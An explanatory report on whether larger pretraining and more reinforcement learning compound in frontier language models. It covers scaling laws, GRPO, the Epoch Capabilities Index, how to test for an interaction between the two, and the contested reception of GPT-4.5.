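# Do larger pretraining and more reinforcement learning compound in frontier AI models?

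## How frontier models are trained and how their progress is measured

Frontier language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose results can be checked.

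Developers can spend more on pretraining or on reinforcement learning (RL). Since late 2024, researchers have disputed which of the two drives progress and whether more of one increases the gains from the other. The two compound if a given amount of RL yields a larger gain on a stronger base model than on a weaker one, and only add if the gain is the same on any base model. The dispute intensified in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which many observers took as proof that larger pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. To judge the dispute, readers need to know what each stage does and costs, and which scales researchers use to measure the results.

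### Pretraining loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the true token gets a little more probability. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

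$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

In the sentence "The kettle is boiling", with each word as one token and the first word given, a model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.01, "is" 0.30 and "boiling" 0.25. The negative logarithms are 4.61, 1.20 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 2.40. A better model might give 0.02, 0.40 and 0.50, for a loss of 1.84. In both cases most of the loss comes from "kettle", which no reader could confidently predict from "The". Real text also contains words that can't be predicted with confidence, so some of the loss remains however much a model is trained.

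Cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity are both names for $L$. Perplexity is $e^L$, which is 11.0 for the first model above and 6.3 for the second, as if each were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's base models, treats perplexity and cross-entropy as equivalent measures. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that with base-2 logarithms, the loss is the number of bits per token that a compression program would need to store the text with the model's help, so better prediction allows greater compression.

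A fall in loss of only 0.1 means that the model gives the true token about 10% more probability, on geometric average over every token in the text. Losses are comparable only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

### Compute and scaling laws

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that is still in general use. To predict one token, a model uses each of its $N$ parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, or $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another $4N$. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes

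$$C \approx 6ND$$

In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule estimates its training compute as 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9e23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) added up each kind of operation for six smaller models and got totals within about 10% of the rule's estimates.

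Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute. With compute allocated optimally, the law was $L \propto C^{-0.050}$, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050}$, or 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12 with successive tenfold increases. The drops shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26 because each is the same proportion of a smaller loss.

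Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable in principle. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of one fixed training schedule for all models, which understated what a smaller amount of data could achieve.

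Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. A stronger base model therefore need not be larger or use more training compute, which matters for any claim about what RL gains from "scale".

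In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitted constants did not match them. They traced most of the mismatch to rounding in the published constants, and the rest to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has $E$ = 1.82, $\alpha$ = 0.35 and $\beta$ = 0.37, and it implies that the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. At that ratio, their formula gives the following losses.

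| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 9 billion | 183 billion | 2.14 | |
| 1e23 | 29 billion | 577 billion | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 1e24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| 1e25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.91 | 0.05 |
| 1e26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.88 | 0.03 |

Each fall is about two-thirds of the one before, although each takes ten times as much compute. The lower rows are extrapolations, because the experiments stopped at models of roughly 16 billion parameters. Data and training methods have also changed since 2022, so the table is best read as history and as an illustration of the curve's shape.

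The last column does not show that models stop getting usefully better. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a third at every step. Neither scaling law has a term for success at tasks, so how much a fall of 0.03 in loss helps in practice has to be measured.

### Reinforcement learning on graded tasks

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate existing text, while RL trains it to produce outputs that earn a good grade, including solutions that nobody has written down. According to the overview *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the most common algorithm in published large-scale work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. One GRPO step goes as follows.

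1. The training program picks a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the model generates a group of rollouts, complete attempts at it. Because the model samples its tokens at random from its own probabilities, the attempts differ.
2. A grader scores each rollout. For mathematics this can be a simple check of the final answer, for code a set of tests, and for less clear-cut work another language model.
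3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is the rollout's "advantage".
4. It then adjusts the parameters so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in one with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits how far any single update can go.

If two of eight rollouts are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The slightly altered model then generates the next group, and over thousands of such steps the patterns that lead to correct answers become more frequent. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

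If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This bears on compounding because RL in this form needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time, but not every time. The feedback is also coarser than in pretraining, where the model's prediction is compared with the correct answer at every token. Here a single grade covers an attempt that may run to many thousands of tokens, so the good and bad steps in it get the same credit.

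Much of the chip time in RL goes to generating attempts. Generating a token takes about $2N$ operations, compared with $6N$ for training on it, but generation uses the chips far less efficiently and so occupies them for longer. The model has to generate tokens one after another, because each depends on the last, while the update can process a finished rollout's tokens in parallel. Developers also discard some attempts. For example, one widely used variant of GRPO drops the tasks that the model always solves and keeps sampling until it has a full batch. When the grader is a language model, it has to generate tokens too.

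RL rollouts can also take a long time. Lambert cites Microsoft AI figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem lasted 7 minutes, and the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. Long rollouts need more memory too, because the system must keep a record of everything the model has written so far. RL therefore has no rule as simple as 6ND, and two RL runs with the same FLOP count may have had very different costs.

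### Inference compute and the o1 charts

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it is run. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ operations per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4e11 FLOP for each token it generates, and a 10,000-token chain of thought takes ten times as much compute as a 1,000-token one. A user can also use more inference compute by generating several answers to the same question and choosing among them.

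OpenAI made the case for using more compute on RL in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used for thinking during the exam. Accuracy climbs fairly steadily in both charts, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of, say, ten percentage points requires multiplying the compute again. The pretraining laws describe the same kind of diminishing return, with loss in place of accuracy.

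Giving o1 more attempts at each problem also raised its score. With one attempt per problem, it averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Because the last step changed both the selection method and the number of attempts, the rise from 83% to 93% cannot be attributed to more attempts alone.

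The charts showed that RL compute and thinking time were both worth increasing. They don't show whether pretraining and RL compound, because both plot a single model family. Testing whether RL improves a stronger base model more would require repeating the left-hand chart for several base models and comparing the slopes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Exams like the AIME have another drawback: models soon reach the top of them. A test that separates the models of 2024 is too easy for those of 2026, and one that is hard enough for the newer models would give the older ones zero. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that benchmark $b$ has a difficulty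 $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models don't all need to be tested on every benchmark, because two models with no benchmark in common can be linked through other models that share benchmarks with both. By mid-2026 the published index drew on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score.

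By convention, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Differences between scores are meant to be comparable, so in theory, according to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

But that equality depends on the chosen curve. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well and leave the ranking of models much the same, but change the distances between them. Ho and colleagues chose this one for simplicity, and they accept that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding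 benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks therefore also affects a model's capability score, which can shift slightly as Epoch AI adds new data, even if the model has not changed.

The shape of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" reported by the evaluator METR, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Linear growth on the index would therefore be exponential growth in time horizon. Changing the scale usually preserves the ranking of two models, but it may change which of two gains is larger. A claim of compounding compares the sizes of gains, so it may hold on one scale and not on another.

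An ECI score also reflects everything that contributed to a result, including inference compute as well as pretraining and RL. Ho and colleagues' entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, is for the model with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the trend on the ECI and two other measures was roughly two to three times steeper for reasoning models than for earlier ones. But heavier RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought had all arrived within the same few months, and the trend lines alone could not separate their effects.

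## What it would mean for the two kinds of scaling to compound

To separate the effects of pretraining, RL and inference compute, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. The experimenter first has to decide what counts as a stronger base model and as more RL.

### Size, compute and loss

"Scaling up the base model" can mean giving it more parameters, spending more compute on pretraining, or lowering its pretraining loss. These often go together, but not always. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed the larger Gopher. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up with a higher loss than one with 600 million. The larger model probably overfit, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training text at the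 expense of predicting new text well.

Loss can also fall while size stays the same. Kim and colleagues trained eight models of 300 million parameters, averaged their predictions, and then trained one new model of the same size to imitate the group. The new model kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model. Better data can help a small model too. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and its mid-2024 rivals were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but about as good or better. tmychow credits higher-quality data late in pretraining and improved post-training.

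Training eight models to get one uses a lot of extra compute, but other advances reduce the compute needed for a given loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and Lynch, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, it could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. A FLOP count therefore can't be converted into base-model strength at a fixed rate. A strong model also doesn't necessarily take a very large amount of compute to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

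Loss is the best of these measures for comparing the strength of base models because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on the RL stage. But it does depend on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI figures measured on the company's own codebase, and a model that predicts code well may be less good at medicine or law.

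An experiment by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) shows why the definition matters. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied RL. The larger model did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller one. This is evidence against compounding if "stronger" means larger. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL substantially larger, which is evidence for compounding if "stronger" means better prepared for the task. Even with the added tokens, the smaller model took less than a third of the larger one's pretraining compute by the 6ND rule.

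### RL compute and inference compute

A developer pays for RL once, during training, and for inference every time someone uses the model. Their effects on scores are easy to confuse because RL teaches models to write longer chains of thought. If a model writes 1,000 tokens per answer before RL and 10,000 after it, the rise in its score reflects both the extra tokens and whatever it learned. A fair test fixes the number of tokens and attempts, although a larger model still uses more inference compute per token.

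"The same amount of RL" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the same number of rollouts or the same amount of compute. A rollout of a given length takes about four times as many operations on a model with four times the parameters, so with equal compute the larger model gets about a quarter as many rollouts. A stronger base could therefore gain more per rollout but less per FLOP. Comparing models at equal rollouts is useful for studying how they learn, but a decision about how to spend a budget calls for a comparison at equal compute.

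### Additive, compounding and substituting gains

Let $b$ be the strength of the base model, $r$ the amount of RL, and $S(b,r)$ the resulting score with inference compute held fixed. Raising RL from $r_0$ to $r_1$ gives a gain of

$$G(b) = S(b,r_1) - S(b,r_0)$$

Gains are additive if $G$ is the same for every $b$. They compound if $G$ rises with $b$. If $G$ falls as $b$ rises, pretraining and RL are substitutes. They produce some of the same improvements, so a model that has had more of one benefits less from the other.

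The smallest test uses two base models and two amounts of RL. With invented scores, it might come out like this:

| | Little RL | Much RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker base | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Stronger base | 25% | 50% | 25 points |

The difference between the two gains, 10 points, is the interaction. Medical researchers use the same calculation when they test two treatments alone and together. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define it as $p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$, which is the success rate with both treatments, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. Here that is 50 − 25 − 25 + 10. The interaction is the same whichever factor we start with, so more RL also raises the gain from a stronger base by 10 points, from 15 to 25.

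All four scores are needed to tell whether the gains compound. Suppose nobody had published the stronger base's score with little RL. We would still know that the finished models score 25% and 50%, and that RL added 15 points to the weaker one. If the missing score was 25%, RL added 25 points to the stronger model and the gains compound. If it was 35%, RL added 15 points to both models and the gains are additive. If it was 40%, RL added only 10 points to the stronger model, and the two kinds of scaling are substitutes.

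Companies rarely release models that fill all four cells, because they tend to improve the base and the RL together. This moves them from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point rise came from each change. GPT-4o and o3 come closer to filling a single row. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their pretraining losses were about the same, while their capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively.

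Even if released models filled the table, the comparison could mislead, because developers choose which models get heavy RL. Athey and Stern studied this problem for firms that adopt several management practices at once, in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, and found that several common methods give biased answers under plausible conditions. An AI company might reserve its heaviest RL for the base models that responded best in small trials, and the published scores would then exaggerate the compounding. A controlled experiment avoids this by giving every base model the same RL.

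A test for compounding still has to measure the base models fairly. Base models often fail to follow instructions or to give answers in the required form, so some of the first gain from RL may be better formatting. Bansal and colleagues gave their base models eight worked examples in the prompt to reduce this problem. Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because errors in all four scores contribute to the error in the interaction. If each model in the table had answered 200 questions once, and the errors were independent, the standard error of the 10-point interaction would be about 6 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce an interaction that large.

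### Four claims under one name

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described pretraining and reasoning as "two complementary paradigms" and predicted that smarter base models would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. Mark Chen, an OpenAI research leader, told Big Technology that a model needs knowledge to build reasoning on, and that the two paradigms feed back into each other. Statements like these can refer to at least four different effects.

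A stronger base might learn faster from RL, or it might reach a higher ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) has a formula that keeps these apart:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $R_C$ is the rate after RL with compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. With $B = 1$, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at three times that compute, and 56% at nine times.

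If a stronger base model learns faster, it should cover more of the distance to its ceiling than a weaker one does with the same RL compute. If both cover the same share, the stronger model isn't learning faster, even if it scores higher throughout, because it may have started ahead. Testing for a higher ceiling requires training both models until their curves flatten. If the stronger model still leads at that point, that is evidence of a higher ceiling. But a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee compounding. If RL takes a weak base from 20% to 60% and a strong one from 40% to 70%, the strong one finishes higher but gains less from RL.

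The two effects are hard to tell apart in short runs, because either can produce a steep early rise. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small language models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended long before the curve levelled off, so instead of the ceiling they measured the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute. On easy puzzles, this measure understated the progress of stronger models because they were already close to full marks, so a benchmark that is too easy can make compounding look like substitution.

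A stronger base might also make better use of long reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving two bases the same RL and plotting each one's accuracy against the number of thinking tokens allowed. If so, the stronger model should gain more from each doubling of tokens, and parallel or converging curves would be evidence against the claim. tmychow makes a different argument, that a bigger and smarter model needs fewer tokens to reach the answer. If that is true, a better base substitutes for some of the thinking. It may still save money, but a model four times larger saves compute only if it uses less than a quarter of the tokens.

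The remaining claim is that RL-trained models may produce data that improves the next generation's pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta used finished models to improve the pretraining of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The finished model rewrote passages of the training text and picked the best of several continuations, and the small model learned from those picks. Compared with ordinary continued pretraining, the small model's text won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons, and its factuality score rose by 36.2% in relative terms.

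This shows that post-trained models can improve pretraining, but not that their RL was responsible. The helpers had 8 billion or 120 billion parameters, so their size may explain much of the benefit. A better test would use the same helper before and after heavy RL to make two base models. If the RL-trained helper produced the better base, that would support the claim that its RL improves pretraining. The two-by-two table can't test this because it takes the strength of each base as given. The gains from pretraining and RL could be purely additive within each generation and still build up from one generation to the next.

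### How the verdict depends on the scale

In the table, RL adds 15 percentage points to the weaker base's success rate and 25 to the stronger one's, so the gains compound. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple for both, from 1:9 to 1:3 for the weaker base and from 1:3 to 1:1 for the stronger, so on that measure the gains are additive. If we instead divide the success rate after RL by the rate before it, the weaker base improves 2.5-fold and the stronger only 2-fold, which is substitution. Walter and Belo note that the absence of an interaction on one scale directly implies an interaction on another.

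The Epoch Capabilities Index would measure these two gains as equal, because on its S-shaped curve, multiplying the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor always adds the same amount of capability. Its result therefore isn't independent evidence that the gains are additive.

The best scale depends on what the reader wants to know:

- Someone who gives a model 1,000 separate tasks, one attempt each, should count percentage points. RL completes 150 more tasks with the weaker base and 250 more with the stronger.
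- Someone who can check answers cheaply and retry until one is right should look at attempts per success. RL cuts these from 10 to 4 for the weaker base and from 4 to 2 for the stronger, so it saves more on the weaker one.
- Where failures are costly, the failure rate matters most. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is less than one point but removes nine failures in ten.
- For comparing models across tests of different difficulty, log-odds are often more useful than points, because they don't squeeze gains together near 0% and 100%.

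Some results don't depend on the scale used to measure performance. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains the general rule, which applies to a plot of score against the amount of RL, with one line for each base model. If the lines don't cross, some stretching of the vertical scale can usually remove the interaction. If the weaker base overtakes the stronger one after heavy RL, no stretching can remove the interaction, because stretching never changes which score is higher. An exception to the rule about lines that don't cross is when RL improves the stronger base and does nothing for the weaker, which counts as compounding on any scale. This could happen when a weak model fails every rollout and has no success to learn from, although a test that is too hard could also hide a small improvement.

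With only four scores, and both factors helping, some scale will always make the gains additive. A larger grid of base models and RL amounts is more informative because a single scale has to fit all of it. Researchers can also guard against choosing a scale that suits their conclusion by naming the scale in advance and publishing the raw scores.

### Why RL can still be the better purchase

Compounding concerns how one investment changes the value of another, but a developer deciding what to buy next compares gains per dollar. Suppose the extra RL in the table costs \$10 million and the stronger base costs \$100 million. Starting from 10%, either one adds 15 points, so RL costs a tenth as much per point and the developer should buy it first. The stronger base would then add 25 points instead of 15, which would lower its price per point from \$6.7 million to \$4 million. Further RL remains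 the better purchase until diminishing returns push its price above \$4 million per point.

Shen and colleagues observed both effects in chess. Models pretrained on more data improved faster under RL, but the optimal share of compute for RL also grew with the budget. For their model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* likewise attributes OpenAI's emphasis on post-training for GPT-5 partly to better marginal returns. A developer that shifts spending from pretraining to RL may therefore be responding to current marginal returns, which is compatible with gains that compound, add or substitute.

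## GPT-4.5: how it was received and whether it was judged fairly

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview" for developers and for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. It was the largest model the company had made and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), the last it planned to release without a chain of thought. Five months earlier, the release of o1 had shown how much RL and long reasoning could improve a model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI put the extra compute into pretraining and added no reasoning training, so observers treated the model as a test of whether larger pretraining still produced worthwhile gains.

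### The model, its price and its scores

In its launch post for GPT-4.5, OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence". It said that more pretraining gives a model broader knowledge and better intuition, while reasoning training teaches it to work through hard problems in science and logic. GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining. OpenAI post-trained it mainly with supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, as it had GPT-4o, and added some new techniques that used data from smaller models.

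Most accounts say GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, but the launch post doesn't give that figure. It comes partly from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had a few days' early access to the model. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes his notes. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), Chen placed the model at the "next order of magnitude", but he counted efficiency improvements as well as compute towards such a step. The system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2025) published with the model, credits it with "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", which, read literally, is a claim about efficiency and not about the size of the training run.

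The name GPT-4.5 fits a tenfold increase in pretraining compute over GPT-4. According to a team member whom Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's convention was a 100-fold increase for each whole GPT number, so half a number corresponds to a tenfold increase. tmychow estimates GPT-4's pretraining at 2e25 to 2.5e25 FLOP, based on its reported size and data and, separately, on the reported chips and training time. Ten times that would be 2e26 to 2.5e26 FLOP.

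OpenAI charged developers \$75 per million input tokens and \$150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with \$2.50 and \$10 for GPT-4o and \$15 and \$60 for o1. Willison used GPT-4.5 to summarise a long online discussion, which took 154 seconds and cost \$2.11. The same job would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices.

OpenAI's launch post gives these scores, with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its highest effort setting where the post specifies one:

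| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), correct | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 37.1% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
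| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 56.8% to 63.2% of cases, depending on the kind of query. Chen gave Kantrowitz higher figures of 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for productivity and knowledge work.

In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed a lower SWE-bench score for o3-mini, 49.3%, and the same 38.0% for GPT-4.5, which cuts o3-mini's lead from 23 points to 11. OpenAI warns that results on this test depend heavily on the prompts and tools the tester gives the model.

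### The reception

Karpathy wrote favorably but cautiously about GPT-4.5, which he found a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. He recalled a hackathon two years earlier where participants had also struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5.

Karpathy also ran a public poll on X comparing unlabelled answers from each model to five prompts. Willison reports that GPT-4o won four. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three prompts as 56%, 43% and 35%. Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), and suspected that the testers with "high taste" noticed things most voters missed.

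Lambert had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious, but admitted in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that they weren't. The model showed no clear jump in the capabilities people were measuring. Lambert still didn't think scaling was dead, and called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time", a model too large to serve cheaply on the hardware then available.

The press was harsher. Axios wrote that the bigger-is-better approach now faced enormous costs, a shortage of good data and diminishing returns. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, wrote that the launch showed OpenAI struggling to stay at the front of the race. Kahn also quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, who called the model "a nothing burger". Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant the model, known internally as Orion, to be GPT-5, but that it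 never showed the across-the-board improvement the name would have required.

OpenAI added to the confusion by including the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" in the first version of the system card, then deleting it within hours without explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* notes that the tenfold efficiency claim disappeared too. In context, the deleted sentence was narrower than the confession many readers took it for. It opened a chapter on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI explained that the model scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of those capabilities and added no new frontier capabilities beyond theirs. This comparison with reasoning models doesn't show how much GPT-4.5 had gained from its pretraining.

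### The argument that pretraining was spent

Few critics wrote the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4.5 was a fair test of scale, because it had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.
2. It was only slightly better than the models before it.
3. Smaller reasoning models beat it.
4. So larger pretraining no longer pays.

The conclusion can mean that more pretraining has stopped making models better, or that in early 2025 it improved them too little to justify the price. Lockwood, who called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", seems to have meant something close to the first, stronger claim. The evidence for the second is much better. Much of the dispute over GPT-4.5 came from people defending one claim against attacks on the other.

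### GPT-4o as the yardstick

A clean test of scale would compare two models that differ only in pretraining compute. The natural comparison for GPT-4.5 was the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but almost everyone, including OpenAI, compared it with GPT-4o. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI had spent nearly two years improving on GPT-4, through several updates, GPT-4 Turbo and many versions of GPT-4o. tmychow thinks these intermediate models are the main reason GPT-4.5 disappointed. Users had already received much of the improvement gradually, so what remained looked small.

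It is also unclear how much more pretraining compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4o. tmychow estimates that GPT-4o was several times smaller than GPT-4, but a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5 used five times as much or fifty.

Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and Lambert thought it likely that OpenAI had trained the latest GPT-4o to imitate GPT-4.5. If so, comparing the two models credited GPT-4o with part of what the larger pretraining run had achieved. Lambert inferred this in Interconnects from common practice, without direct evidence.

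Comparisons of the two products also reflected differences in post-training. GPT-4.5's was fairly new, while OpenAI had been refining the smaller GPT-4o for months. A developer can run many more rounds of post-training on a small model in the same time, and Lambert suggests that this is why GPT-4o's writing did so well in the poll.

One difference between the models supports the critics' view. According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-4.5 also had improvements in architecture and optimisation. Those should have made it better than ten times the compute alone would have. So if its advantage over the original GPT-4 was disappointing, the part due to compute was even smaller.

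### How large the gains were

GPT-4.5 improved substantially on GPT-4o in several tests. Its AIME score was almost four times as high, and its SimpleQA score was 24 points higher. In OpenAI's system card, accuracy on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, rose from 28% to 78%. The gains were much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, at 7 points, and on MMMLU, at less than 4.

Scores on some of these tests were closer to the maximum than on others, so odds give a fairer comparison than points. The odds of a correct answer rose about 5.7-fold on AIME, 2.7-fold on SimpleQA and 2.2-fold on GPQA, but only 1.4-fold on SWE-bench and 1.3-fold on MMMLU. "Only slightly better" is a fair description of the last two results. Someone who used the model mainly for programming would have had good reason to be unimpressed.

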